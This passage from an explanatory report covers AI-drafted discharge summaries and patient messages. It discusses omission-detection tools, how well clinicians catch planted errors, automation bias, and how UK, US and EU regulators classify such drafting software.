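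In the private discharge summaries, 94% had at least one omission that CARE had not shown. This is consistent with CARE's guarantee, which covers the average share of omissions missed. If a document has 20 omissions and CARE shows 19, it has missed only 5%. But a hospital can't conclude from the guarantee that any particular patient's summary is complete.

The guarantee also holds only if future documents resemble the sample, and it covers only errors as GPT-5 defined them. Two clinicians checked 46 documents, none of which were private discharge summaries. CARE flagged 88% of the unsupported sentences they identified. In the consultation notes, it missed an average of 7% of the omissions one clinician marked and 21% of those the other marked. It therefore met its 15% target under the first clinician's view of which omissions were important, but not under the second's.

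### Did the list help clinicians?

In a small experiment, three clinicians from CARE's research team completed 75 reviews of visit notes and hospital courses, 37 with CARE's help and 38 without. In each review, they highlighted important facts missing from the draft and then edited it.

| Measure | Without CARE | With CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or shown by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
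| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The main result in *CARE* is the rise to 79.0%, but that figure includes every omission CARE displayed, even those the clinician ignored. The second row, which shows what clinicians detected themselves, is a better measure of whether the list helped. It rose by ten percentage points, which could be due to chance with so few reviews.

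However, GPT-5 assessed 70 of the final drafts and found that editing had reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points both with and without CARE. Clinicians using CARE may have noticed more omissions without adding more of the missing facts. No clinician scored the finished summaries, so this result is also uncertain.

Many of CARE's suggestions were wrong, which may be one reason. It showed about 25 source sentences per review, and GPT-5 labeled only 17.7% of them as omissions. The clinicians' own highlights were no more accurate, at 15.2%. The experiment also used an earlier version of CARE, which showed only 57% of the omissions by itself. The current version finds more, but it might also give reviewers more to read.

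Without CARE, one clinician found 70% of the omissions, another 63% and the third only 20%. With CARE, the third clinician found 33%, still far below what the others found without it. A hospital that tested such a tool with one careful reviewer could therefore misjudge how well it would work for everyone else.

### Disclosure checklists in finance

Accountants already use a check with the same structure as the four-step system. A disclosure checklist turns the requirements of accounting standards into a long list of questions, and large accounting firms publish versions of it. One question might be whether the company breached a loan covenant during the year and, if so, whether the accounts give the details. The person completing the checklist doesn't have to notice unprompted that something is missing, because the items to look for are listed.

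Such checklists mainly cover the financial statements and their notes. The invented company has disclosed its covenant waiver in a note, so its accounts could pass even though the commentary never mentions the waiver. To protect someone who reads only the commentary, the company would also need to check that the commentary mentions each important disclosure.

Software could do part of this by taking each answer from the completed checklist and having a language model look for it in the draft commentary. But not every disclosure in the notes belongs in the commentary, so someone would still have to decide which ones are material, which is the first of the two questions applied to an investor instead of the GP.

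A checklist also covers only what its writers thought to include. It would prompt the company to consider the waiver, but perhaps not the resignation of the engineer who designed its best-selling product. The finance department could add its own questions each year, based on board minutes, lender correspondence and the previous year's commentary.

The financial studies described earlier did not test this kind of check, so financial commentaries have no equivalent of the 24.6% and 36.9% detection rates for consultation notes. To measure one, a company would have to remove known material facts from past commentaries and count how many of them its check found.

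## Review by the clinician who signs

The last check on a draft discharge summary is a doctor reading it, whatever automated checks the hospital runs first. The doctor can add a decision nobody wrote down, ask the patient about smoking or ring the radiologist. But the doctor is busy, may hardly know the patient, and is reading a text that already looks finished.

### From draft to signature

Stanford's MedAgentBrief wrote its drafts overnight. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), many of the omissions physicians reported were events after the draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes. A physician therefore had to check the text and remember what had happened since the draft was written.

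Other hospitals put the draft inside the record system. UCSF's *Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning Demonstration Projects 2025* includes a proposal to add a model's draft to the hospital's discharge screen. The system already fills in the medication list and referrals, but the doctor writes the narrative by hand. The draft narrative would appear next to the medication list, which is taken from fixed fields. If the narrative contained "ramipril continued" and the list had no ramipril, a doctor who compared them would see the conflict.

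In a trial registered on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the treating physician starts the discharge in a hospital application, which then displays the model's draft. The physician can correct, lengthen or shorten it, and the text enters the medical record only after the physician confirms it.

Long before language models arrived, doctors edited text they had not written. At NYU Langone, a large New York hospital system, staff keep a running summary throughout the stay, and the software copies it into the discharge summary. Whoever is on duty at discharge is expected to tidy it. Checking such a text properly is slow, partly because about 80% of an electronic patient record is free text, according to Goldsmith and colleagues.

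A doctor who signs the summary vouches for both what it says and what it leaves out, and takes on any legal duty to review it. The signature doesn't show whether the doctor checked a given line against the chart, remembered it, or accepted it because it sounded right.

### Residents editing AI and physician text

The NYU Langone researchers tested this editing step in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, using 100 general medical admissions of four to eight days from December 2023. Clinicians had written a hospital course for each admission at the time, and a tool in Epic's record system used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write a second one from the free-text notes.

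Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) then edited the texts without knowing who or what had written them. They had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve each text. They aimed to make each hospital course complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations, which here means both additions and alterations.

| Average per hospital course | AI draft | Physician's text |
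|---|---|---|
| Words before editing | 282 | 226 |
| Words after editing | 237 | 207 |
| Share of the text changed | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |

Residents changed a smaller share of the AI drafts, mainly because they added less to them. They also changed fewer characters in total in the AI drafts, but that difference could be due to chance.

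Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions, with two physicians rating each pair. They judged the edited AI texts more complete than the physicians' texts and about as concise and cohesive. They saw no difference in confabulations in 129 of 200 ratings, preferred the physician's text in 52 and preferred the AI text in 19. In 43 of the 52, they rated the physician's text only slightly better. They attributed many of the AI confabulations to awkward wording and events in the wrong order.

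The amount of editing is a poor guide to safety. Correcting "ramipril continued" to "ramipril stopped" takes six character changes, or about 0.3% of a typical AI draft in this study. Adding "9 mm lung nodule; repeat CT in three months" would change about 2%. These two small edits could remove the most serious risks to the patient, yet a resident could rewrite a third of the draft for style without making either of them.

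### What the NYU Langone design can show

The researchers call their result the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. They list automation bias as a possible cause, along with the model, the prompt, how the software processed the notes, and the study design.

The study can't separate these causes because nobody counted the confabulations before editing. Suppose the AI drafts started with ten and the physicians' texts with five, and residents removed 60% from each. The AI drafts would still have four and the physicians' texts two, even though the residents had checked both equally well. Showing that the residents checked the AI text less carefully would require knowing what share of the errors they removed from each.

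The residents also didn't know which texts came from a machine, though some may have guessed, so the study can't show whether knowing that software wrote a text makes people trust it more. It could at most detect a tendency to trust fluent prose. An experiment could test the effect of knowing by giving two groups of doctors the same draft and telling only one group that a model wrote it.

Time pressure may have increased the number of errors that remained after review. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, reading an AI draft once takes more than a minute, which leaves less than two minutes to check and correct it. In a commentary on the study, *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) agree that some time limit is realistic, but point out that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may not be enough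 to notice subtle errors.

Part of the problem was specific to that version of the tool. GPT-4 could not process the notes from a whole stay at once, so the software summarised each note, combined these into daily summaries, and then summarised the changes from day to day. This often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need this workaround.

William Small, who led the study, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* that the next step was a randomised trial. The hospital would turn the tool on for some clinicians and compare their note quality and time spent on notes with those of colleagues without it. As of early December 2026, that trial appears to have no public registration or results. NYU Langone has completed a different trial, in which patients received AI-written discharge instructions, as described in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's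 *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Create Patient-Friendly Discharge Summaries*.

Other randomised trials may not answer the question either. Syfrah lists a pilot as withdrawn; it aimed to prepare for a larger trial of AI-assisted discharge summaries and patient outcomes. A trial with 284 outpatient physicians, described in UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, mainly measures their perceived workload, which a tool could reduce even if more errors reached patients.

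### Errors planted in messages to patients

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by planting known errors in drafts. Biro and colleagues (2025) did this with AI-drafted replies to patients' online messages, in an experiment described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed 18 drafts in a simulation. Four drafts contained a serious error:

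- A misspelled medicine name
- Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- A reply that failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- A reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error in each of the four faulty drafts, and seven to nine sent each one unchanged. Only one physician corrected all four. Yet 18 said they trusted the AI's performance, and 15 believed the drafts were safe to use.

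The misspelling and the vaccination advice were visible errors. In the other two cases, the main problem was that the draft lacked a warning to seek urgent care. Only five physicians noticed the child's ketoacidosis, and at most seven noticed any one of the other errors. Physicians seem to have caught visible errors little more often than missing warnings, but two examples of each are too few to tell whether omissions are generally harder to catch.

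The missing lung nodule could be even harder to catch than these omissions. The patient's message described the worrying symptoms, so a physician who read it carefully could find them on the same screen as the draft, whereas the nodule is described in a radiologist's report that the doctor may never open.

All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have made similar mistakes without them. A physician writing from scratch wouldn't have copied an error from a draft, but might still have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug.

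Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant. AHRQ, the US government's health care quality agency, says people also monitor other automated systems less closely when those systems are rarely wrong. Better drafting models could therefore reduce the number of errors while lowering the share that reviewers catch. For example, if serious errors fell from 20 to 10 per 100 drafts, but reviewers caught a quarter of them instead of half, the number reaching patients would fall only from 10 to 7.5.

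This experiment seems to have no published equivalent for discharge summaries. One would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could remove a follow-up test from some drafts and change a medicine in others, then ask the treating doctors to edit and sign them in a simulation.

### Where the saved time comes from

Stanford's physicians felt that drafts saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the logged saving was about three minutes. Nearly a third of the physicians put the saving at more than 15 minutes, according to TechTarget. The median summary took 10.7 minutes in the logs before the pilot, so drafts could not have saved 15 minutes on a typical summary if the logs captured all the work.

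The logs measured time in the discharge summary, but doctors also read notes elsewhere in the record. Some of the time physicians felt they saved could have come from searching the chart less. Liang, the Stanford physician, told Stanford University that a summary takes her 15 to 30 minutes.

Writing a discharge summary overlaps with checking it, because a doctor who writes the hospital course has to look up what happened and might come across a nodule while searching for creatinine results. If the doctor starts from an AI draft, they can skip that search and still produce a polished summary.

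The physicians' texts in the NYU Langone study averaged 226 words, which would take roughly five to six minutes to type at 40 words a minute. A three-minute saving could therefore come entirely from typing, but some of a 15-minute saving would have to come from reading or thinking less. To check whether doctors read less when they have a draft, a hospital could compare which notes they open before signing with and without one.

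Studies of other documents give mixed results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a live trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies to patients. With AI drafts, physicians spent more time reading and no less time replying, and their replies were longer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

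*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (Dartmouth, 2026) warns that editing AI replies may take doctors longer than writing their own. The researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians and compared AI replies with real ones, which is less direct evidence than timing doctors at work.

Unwanted drafts also take time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, although 80% of messages received no reply.

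Orthopaedic physicians in *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* took an average of 55 seconds to edit an AI note of a new patient visit and 81 seconds to write a note themselves. Editing would save about 17 minutes over 40 new patients. A note of one visit is much easier to check than a summary of a five-day stay, because the doctor doesn't have to reconstruct what other people did.

Less effort can be worthwhile even if the work is no faster, but three of the ten Stanford physicians who completed the surveys reported a higher mental workload during the pilot, and two had higher burnout scores. The researchers warn that hospitals could give doctors more patients if the drafts save time or effort. That would leave less time for the review that is supposed to make the drafts safe.

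### How much a reviewer has to catch

The case for review by a responsible clinician is reasonable. Doctors already sign summaries that junior colleagues drafted or copied from earlier notes, and those contain errors too. The signing doctor can question the patient, knows of decisions that were never recorded, and has the authority to change a plan. In the Stanford pilot, physicians reported no draft that was likely to cause severe harm. In the NYU Langone study, edited AI texts were about as good overall as edited physician texts, and more complete.

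The argument against this arrangement is that it makes one tired clinician responsible for catching errors that people are known to miss. Subramanian and Rosner warn of overreliance, lost skills and growing complacency, and ask whether clinicians will start to imitate a tool's mistakes. The hospital chooses the software and sets the workload, but the doctor signs the summary, and being told to be careful doesn't give the doctor more time to read the chart.

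Both sides can agree on a minimum test: an edited draft should contain no more errors than a summary the doctor would have written alone. The error counts from UCSF show how much the reviewer would have to catch. There were 1.75 omissions per AI draft and 0.86 per doctor's summary, so the share of omissions that the reviewer must find and fix is at least:

1 − 0.86 / 1.75 = 0.51, or 51%

For inaccuracies, the same calculation gives 1 − 0.65 / 0.93, or 30%. The drafts had slightly fewer hallucinations than the doctors' summaries, so the reviewer could miss every hallucination and still pass.

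In the planted-error experiment, no more than 35% of physicians caught any given error. Clinicians in the CARE study, who were looking specifically for omissions, highlighted about half of them without help. The studies used different documents and definitions, but a rough comparison suggests that ordinary review could be good enough for inaccuracies at a hospital like UCSF and may well fall short for omissions.

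At Imperial, where reviewers rated the AI drafts less potentially harmful than the clinicians' summaries, the drafts would pass the test on average even if nobody corrected them. A hospital can therefore rely more on review if its existing summaries are poor, but only because the drafts are held to a lower standard. The signature alone looks like a weak safeguard against the most serious errors, which at UCSF were nearly all omissions, and the design of the review could make a real difference to them.

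### Designing the review

The table gives a judgement about which errors in the pneumonia patient's draft each design would help a doctor notice.

| Design | "Ramipril continued" | "Never smoked" | Missing nodule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links from statements to sources | Yes, if the link leads to the day 2 note | Yes, because there is no source to link to | No |
| Marks on uncertain passages | Yes, if the software finds the conflict | Probably | No |
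| Required fields for medicines and follow-up | Yes, if the doctor checks the orders | No | Yes, if a field asks about scan recommendations |
| A checklist made before reading the draft | Yes, if the doctor knows about the change | Unlikely | Yes, if the doctor knows about the nodule |
| A reviewer who knows the patient | Probably | Possibly | Only if that person has read the scan report |

After the study, NYU Langone and Epic linked each fact in a draft to a clinical note. This should make checking faster, but they have not published a test of whether residents miss fewer errors with the links. Links are less helpful for errors of sequence, which were common in that study. A draft can put a fever and an antibiotic in the wrong order even when both links are correct, and the reviewer would have to open both notes and compare the times to find the error.

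According to epocrates, physicians in the Stanford pilot never reported a wrong citation. But physicians who didn't open the links could have missed errors, so a hospital should record how often its doctors open them.

Marking uncertain passages draws doctors' attention to them, but they may then read the unmarked text less carefully. False alarms, like those at Duke, add to the problem. Tests of this marking should therefore count the errors doctors miss in unmarked text as well as those they find in marked text.

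Required fields make the doctor enter information that the draft may have left out. For a stopped medicine, the fields could cover the reason, the condition for restarting it and who will decide. For follow-up, they could cover which tests were recommended in a report, when each is due and who will book it. These are sensible places to start because models have had particular trouble with medicines and plans.

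If the model fills in the fields and the doctor only clicks "confirm", the doctor is again reviewing a draft, and a hurried doctor can leave a preselected "no follow-up needed" in place. The form could instead start blank and display the radiologist's recommendation beside the question. The studies of AI-drafted summaries described so far did not test whether such fields reduce errors.

Some indirect evidence supports making a checklist before reading the draft. In an experiment described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, both physicians and members of the public deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. The effect was particularly strong when an explanation from a language model came first. AHRQ describes a related problem, in which a plausible suggestion makes people less likely to consider alternatives.

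The software could keep the draft hidden until the doctor has typed the few things the GP must know. For this patient, the list might be "ramipril stopped, kidney blood test day 9, CT for nodule". The doctor, or a model, could then check the draft for each item. Writing the list might take up one of the three minutes that drafts saved at Stanford. The Columbia experiment was about recommendations, not documents, so a hospital would need to test whether the delay is worth it.

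The list can contain only what the doctor knows or looks up, so it matters who reviews the draft. The residents at NYU Langone did not know the patients they were reading about, whereas the Stanford physicians were treating theirs and could spot events that the overnight draft had missed. But even a treating doctor may have arrived late in the stay. Liang found drafts most useful for patients whose care she had joined late, and those are also the drafts she would be least able to check from memory.

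When a hospital can't keep the same doctor on the ward, the outgoing doctor can pass on a list of unfinished matters, and some hospitals may soon use AI to draft it. Syfrah reproduces the registration of a randomised trial, with a target of 90 participants, in which a model drafts the handover from one senior hospital doctor to the next. The doctors must review and edit the draft before finalising it, and the trial will measure writing time and exhaustion. If the model leaves the nodule out of the handover and the outgoing doctor doesn't notice, the next doctor will have no reason to look for it in the discharge summary.

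## What health regulators require

A company or public body that makes a tool to draft text for clinicians to review can also have legal duties, most of which depend on whether the tool is a medical device. In Great Britain, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. A discharge summary deals with all three, but the manufacturer can argue that drafting one is only paperwork. The National Health Service (NHS) faced this question with a tool of its own.

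### NHS England's discharge summary tool

In August 2025, the government announced an AI tool that drafts hospital discharge summaries, as reported in Digital Health News' *AI-assisted tool on FDP will help write hospital discharge letters* (2025). Chelsea and Westminster, a London hospital trust, developed the tool, which runs on the federated data platform (FDP), a national NHS data system. According to NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Discharge Summary (AI Assisted DSUM) FDP product privacy notice*, the tool drafts the summary from the patient's record at the trust. A clinician then reviews and finalises the draft, which goes to the patient and the GP.

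The trust has used the tool since August 2025, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026). In September, the FDP team demonstrated it to an advisory group that includes the Royal College of GPs. Members asked whether the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) had classified it as a medical device. The trust was already using the tool, but the team said it was still discussing classification with the MHRA. Members also warned that summaries could lose clinically relevant information and so affect later care. The team replied that several validation steps reduced this risk.

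By December 2025, HSJ's *FDP AI tool at centre of regulatory row* (2025) was calling this a "spiralling regulatory row". In March 2026 the Royal College of GPs asked for an independent evaluation before any wider use. It wanted tests in different clinical settings, including busy ones, and full publication of the findings, to show that the tool was at least as safe as current practice. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, had received assurances that a human would sign every summary but was still worried about the speed of the rollout.

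Comparing AI drafts with current practice is sensible, but each hospital would need to make its own comparison, because AI drafts compared well with clinicians' summaries at Imperial and less well at UCSF.

Jonathan Orritt of NHS England demonstrated the tool at a trade show in April 2026. It uses models such as Claude and ChatGPT to write parts of the summary. EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* describes it as a Class I medical device, and Orritt said it was the first AI device with NHS England as its manufacturer.

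### What Class I self-declaration involves

UK law sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. From Class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called an approved body has to certify the device. For an ordinary Class I device, the manufacturer does the assessment itself:

1. It defines the device's intended purpose and decides that Class I applies.
2. It assembles technical documents, including a risk assessment and clinical evidence.
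3. It declares that the device meets the legal requirements and adds the conformity mark.
4. It registers the device with the MHRA.

The manufacturer must also monitor the device in use and report serious incidents. Registration does not mean the MHRA has found that the device works. NHS England's tool could therefore become a Class I device without the independent evaluation that the GPs had requested.

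Software belongs in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", which includes providing decisive information for a diagnosis. Most other software devices fall into Class I. This division suits a tool that suggests pneumonia from a set of symptoms, but it is awkward for ranking the risks of a summary. If a draft omits a lung nodule, any harm comes from the GP not following it up. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which records a February 2026 discussion and is not official policy, notes that the classification rules have historically focused on physical harm, while software can cause harm indirectly.

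### The July 2026 guidance

On 29 July 2026 the MHRA published guidance on ambient voice technology, its term for AI tools that capture speech and turn it into text or other outputs. AI scribes are the main example. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives nine examples, five of which are not medical devices. The table shows those closest to discharge summaries.

| What the product does | Medical device? |
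|---|---|
| Drafts a discharge summary from the patient record or a consultation for a clinician to edit | No |
| Arranges information from a consultation into lists and points out possible gaps for a clinician to accept or reject | No |
| Offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses, follow-up or treatment | Yes |
| Only summarises a consultation, but the manufacturer claims it guides diagnosis and improves outcomes | Yes |
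| Saves notes without review, then decides which tests are needed and orders them | Yes |

A tool that copied the radiologist's advice to repeat the pneumonia patient's CT scan would be presenting existing information. If the tool instead inferred from "9 mm nodule" that the patient needed a scan in three months, it would be recommending care and would probably be a medical device, even though the signing doctor could see the same sentence in both cases.

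The second row is relevant to omission checks. Software that displayed the prompt "Who will book the CT?" might count as a reminder about missing data. Software that ranked the nodule as critical because it might be cancer would be closer to medical judgement, and the MHRA gives no example of such a check. A manufacturer might therefore hesitate to add that kind of check to a tool that is otherwise exempt.

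Marketing can also determine whether a product counts as a medical device. If two AI scribes ran the same software and only one was advertised as improving patient outcomes, only that one would be a device. A disclaimer doesn't cancel such a claim. An unintended suggestion from a general-purpose model doesn't by itself give the product a new purpose, but the MHRA expects manufacturers to design products that behave as described and to reduce known hazards through design before relying on warnings. It names hallucination as one such hazard but sets no test for omissions.

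NHS policy used to be stricter. Sinclair McAusland explains in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare* that earlier NHS England guidance treated a transcription tool as a medical device if it produced summaries for a medical purpose. Suppliers also needed Class I registration to join the NHS list of voice products, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*.

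The college objects that these tools do more than record, because they select which information is important enough to include. The objection is strong, since a model that leaves out the nodule in effect classes it as unimportant, whatever purpose the manufacturer put on the label. The college also expects responsibility for omissions and other errors to fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports similar dismay among doctors and patient advocates, who argue that doctors have no training in judging the accuracy of these products. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the technology trade body techUK welcomed the clarity.

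Without Class I status for these tools, patients mainly lose the protection of the manufacturer's legal duty to monitor a device and report serious incidents. That loss could matter a good deal for omissions, which may come to light only months after discharge. Class I status would not have given patients an independent test of the tools before use.

### Tools that never listen

The guidance covers voice products, while NHS England's tool drafts from the medical record. The guidance's discharge summary example is close to this case, since the draft may draw on "sources such as the electronic patient record". But the example still involves a voice product, and the MHRA's reasoning refers to summarising a clinician's interactions with a patient as well as presenting existing information.

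The same reasoning probably applies to a tool that works only from records. The MHRA bases its decisions on a product's intended purpose, not its technology, so working from records instead of recorded speech should not turn an administrative tool into a diagnostic one. If anything, a tool that only restates the record has less opportunity to go beyond it. But no sentence in the guidance settles the question, and the guidance is not a complete statement of the law.

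Clinician review is a weaker safeguard for drafts from records than for consultation notes. A clinician who has just finished a consultation can check the note against a fresh memory of it, while a doctor signing a summary of a five-day stay may have been present for only part of it. This is a practical argument for treating the two differently, but the definition of a medical device does not depend on how much the reviewer can remember.

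Three months after the manufacturer of NHS England's tool presented it as a Class I device, the MHRA described a very similar function as outside device law. A manufacturer can have other reasons for device status, such as the claims it makes or features it plans to add. If NHS England kept the registration, it would also keep the monitoring and reporting duties, which would be useful for a tool that may spread to many hospitals.

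### Duties that remain without device status

Hospitals in England have safety duties whether or not a product is a medical device. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* explains two clinical safety standards. Under DCB0129, the supplier must make a safety case for the product. Under DCB0160, the hospital assesses the risks of using it locally, keeps a log of hazards and plans how to monitor them. Safety requirements apply to all digital products in the NHS, including tools that draft only from records and do not listen to consultations.

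NHS England's guidance on AI scribes comes closest to an official demand for evidence on omissions. It lists missing critical information among the possible hazards and tells buyers to clarify what evidence the supplier has on "rate of errors, omissions and other dysfunctions". A hospital could easily ask the supplier of a discharge summary tool for the same evidence. The guidance sets no maximum rate and no standard way of counting, so two suppliers' figures might not be comparable.

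The NHS list of voice product suppliers offers limited reassurance because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that they have completed the requirements. Hospitals may run pilots for up to four months, but suppliers must still follow the rules during a pilot. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, may also look at whether a hospital has deployed a technology safely, trained its staff and given them a way to report problems.

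On the day the MHRA published its guidance, the heads of technology at NHS England and of the MHRA wrote to hospital leaders. Their letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), makes users responsible for reviewing and approving any output before anyone relies on it for care. Boards should make sure that staff are trained, someone is accountable for review, and the organisation considers automation bias. Contracts should let hospitals audit a supplier and deal with changes, including updates to its AI model.

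The letter does not tell boards to find out how many errors their staff catch. A hospital could train every doctor, record every approval and satisfy the letter without knowing whether its doctors would notice a missing scan recommendation. In the planted-error experiment with patient messages, most physicians missed each error.

If a patient is harmed, it is hard to predict who would pay. NHS England calls liability for AI products largely uncharted, with little case law. A hospital may owe the patient a duty that it can't pass on, so it could end up liable if the supplier has not accepted responsibility or lacks enough insurance. The hospital can share the cost through a contract, but only if it negotiates this before something goes wrong.

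### Healthwatch's cases

A month after the guidance, the patient watchdog Healthwatch England warned about errors in the 27 AI scribes it found in use. Stanciuc describes several:

- A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient heard that they had the damage. This is an alteration.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should seek a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. This is an omission.
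- A note had a doctor telling a patient to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. This is an addition.

Patients often noticed the errors themselves. They are good at spotting a drug they don't take, but they can't easily notice advice they never heard, so collected cases will tend to contain more additions and alterations than omissions. The cases also can't show how common any of these errors is. Healthwatch's examples come from recorded consultations with the patient in the room, not from summaries drafted from hospital records.

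The MHRA's account of its February workshop lists a scribe by Tortus, the company behind the study by Asgari and colleagues, as a self-declared Class I device. Stanciuc's statement that the MHRA has not classified AI scribes as devices is therefore too broad. People at the workshop pointed out that an error about an allergy matters more than many other mistakes, and that even a low error rate can affect many patients when a tool is widely used. Both points are reasons to regulate by the harm an error could do, which a single accuracy figure does not show.

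England's health safety investigation body, HSSIB, has announced an inquiry into voice tools in hospitals, where it considers the safety implications "not fully understood" (*Our response to the National Commission recommendations on safe adoption of AI*).

### The National Commission

The MHRA launched a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its central conclusion, according to the MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026), is that regulation should be more proportionate, follow a product throughout its life and involve the whole health system.

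According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission criticised self-declaration. It found that many AI products are in Class I because their manufacturers classified them that way, which limits what is known about their risks and benefits. Some of these products may need more oversight than registration before hospitals use them. The Commission also wants a clearer definition of a device, fines for manufacturers that break the rules, and more regular reports on how AI devices perform.

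Under the Commission's proposal, manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators would each have distinct duties, and contracts would set out who controls which risks. The aim is to avoid leaving frontline staff, such as the doctor who signs a discharge summary, "carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". For discharge summaries, a hospital might have to provide time for review and a supplier might have to test for omissions, though HTN's account of the proposals does not include that detail.

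Many respondents to the Commission's earlier consultation shared its doubts. HTN reports that 73% disagreed that the present framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 61% thought its requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient. The respondents were not a random sample, so these figures are weak evidence of wider opinion.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, and the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) sets out the next steps. The MHRA promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026 and a consultation in 2027 on which products are devices and which class they belong in. A full timetable is due by spring 2027. Templeman-Coleman's *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock* (2026) describes how NHS England has already used an MHRA test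 environment to study updates to a summarisation tool.

Accepting a recommendation does not change the law, so the July guidance still applies until new rules replace it. Better monitoring of devices would make little difference to products outside device law. The 2027 consultation on the definition is therefore probably the most important step for drafting tools.

### United States

American law reaches a similar result by a different route. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision support software out of the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains the exemption in guidance that it revised in January 2026. The software has to meet four conditions:

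1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, for example from a patient's record.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A draft that only restates the record seems unlikely to count as a medical device, although the conditions were not designed for discharge summaries. If the draft also recommended restarting ramipril, then under the fourth condition the doctor would need to see the creatinine results and the reason for stopping the drug.

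Like citations, this condition does not protect against omissions. A draft that omits the nodule makes no recommendation about it, so the reviewer has no stated basis to check.

Since January 2025, federal rules have required developers of certified health-record software to tell users about the predictive tools they supply, including the intended use, the training data and how well the tool performed in tests. The rules may cover a drafting tool if it supports clinical decisions, but might not cover one sold purely for paperwork. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing the requirement to provide these descriptions, often called model cards. A hospital can protect itself by asking for the same information in its contract.

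The discharge summary also has to meet the federal content rules, whoever or whatever writes it.

A California law known as AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write messages or letters to patients about clinical matters. The text must include a notice that AI produced it and instructions for reaching a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed the text.

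Exempting reviewed drafts from the AI notice makes sense if review reliably turns a draft into the professional's own work, but the law doesn't require evidence that it does. Suppose a doctor skims a plain-language letter and misses that it omits the repeat CT scan. The patient receives no AI notice, so they have less reason to question the letter than if nobody had reviewed it.

### The Pieces settlement

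Texas used consumer protection law against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals software for summarising patients' conditions and treatment. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that these figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024.

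The settlement included no fine. For five years, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or have an independent auditor support the claim. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

A rate this low would be very hard to prove. Suppose it refers to summaries, and reviewers check *n* of them without finding a severe hallucination. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, they need:

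0.99999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≈ 300,000

To test the company's claim about severe errors, a hospital with 30,000 discharges a year would need ten years of summaries and reviewers who missed nothing. Counting sentences instead of summaries would provide a large enough sample sooner, but the claim would then be about errors per sentence. The result also depends on how the company defines "severe".

Even an accurate hallucination rate does not normally count omissions. A tool could invent nothing in 300,000 summaries and still leave a scan recommendation out of thousands of them. The settlement requires Pieces to explain any figures it publishes, but not to measure omissions, which may be the errors hospitals most need to know about.

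### European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from intended purpose. Its Rule 11 puts software in Class IIa or higher if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, which is broader than the British test of direct diagnosis. Other software devices are in Class I. A GP uses a discharge summary to decide whether to restart ramipril, so a tool whose manufacturer intends it to inform such decisions could need certification by an independent body.

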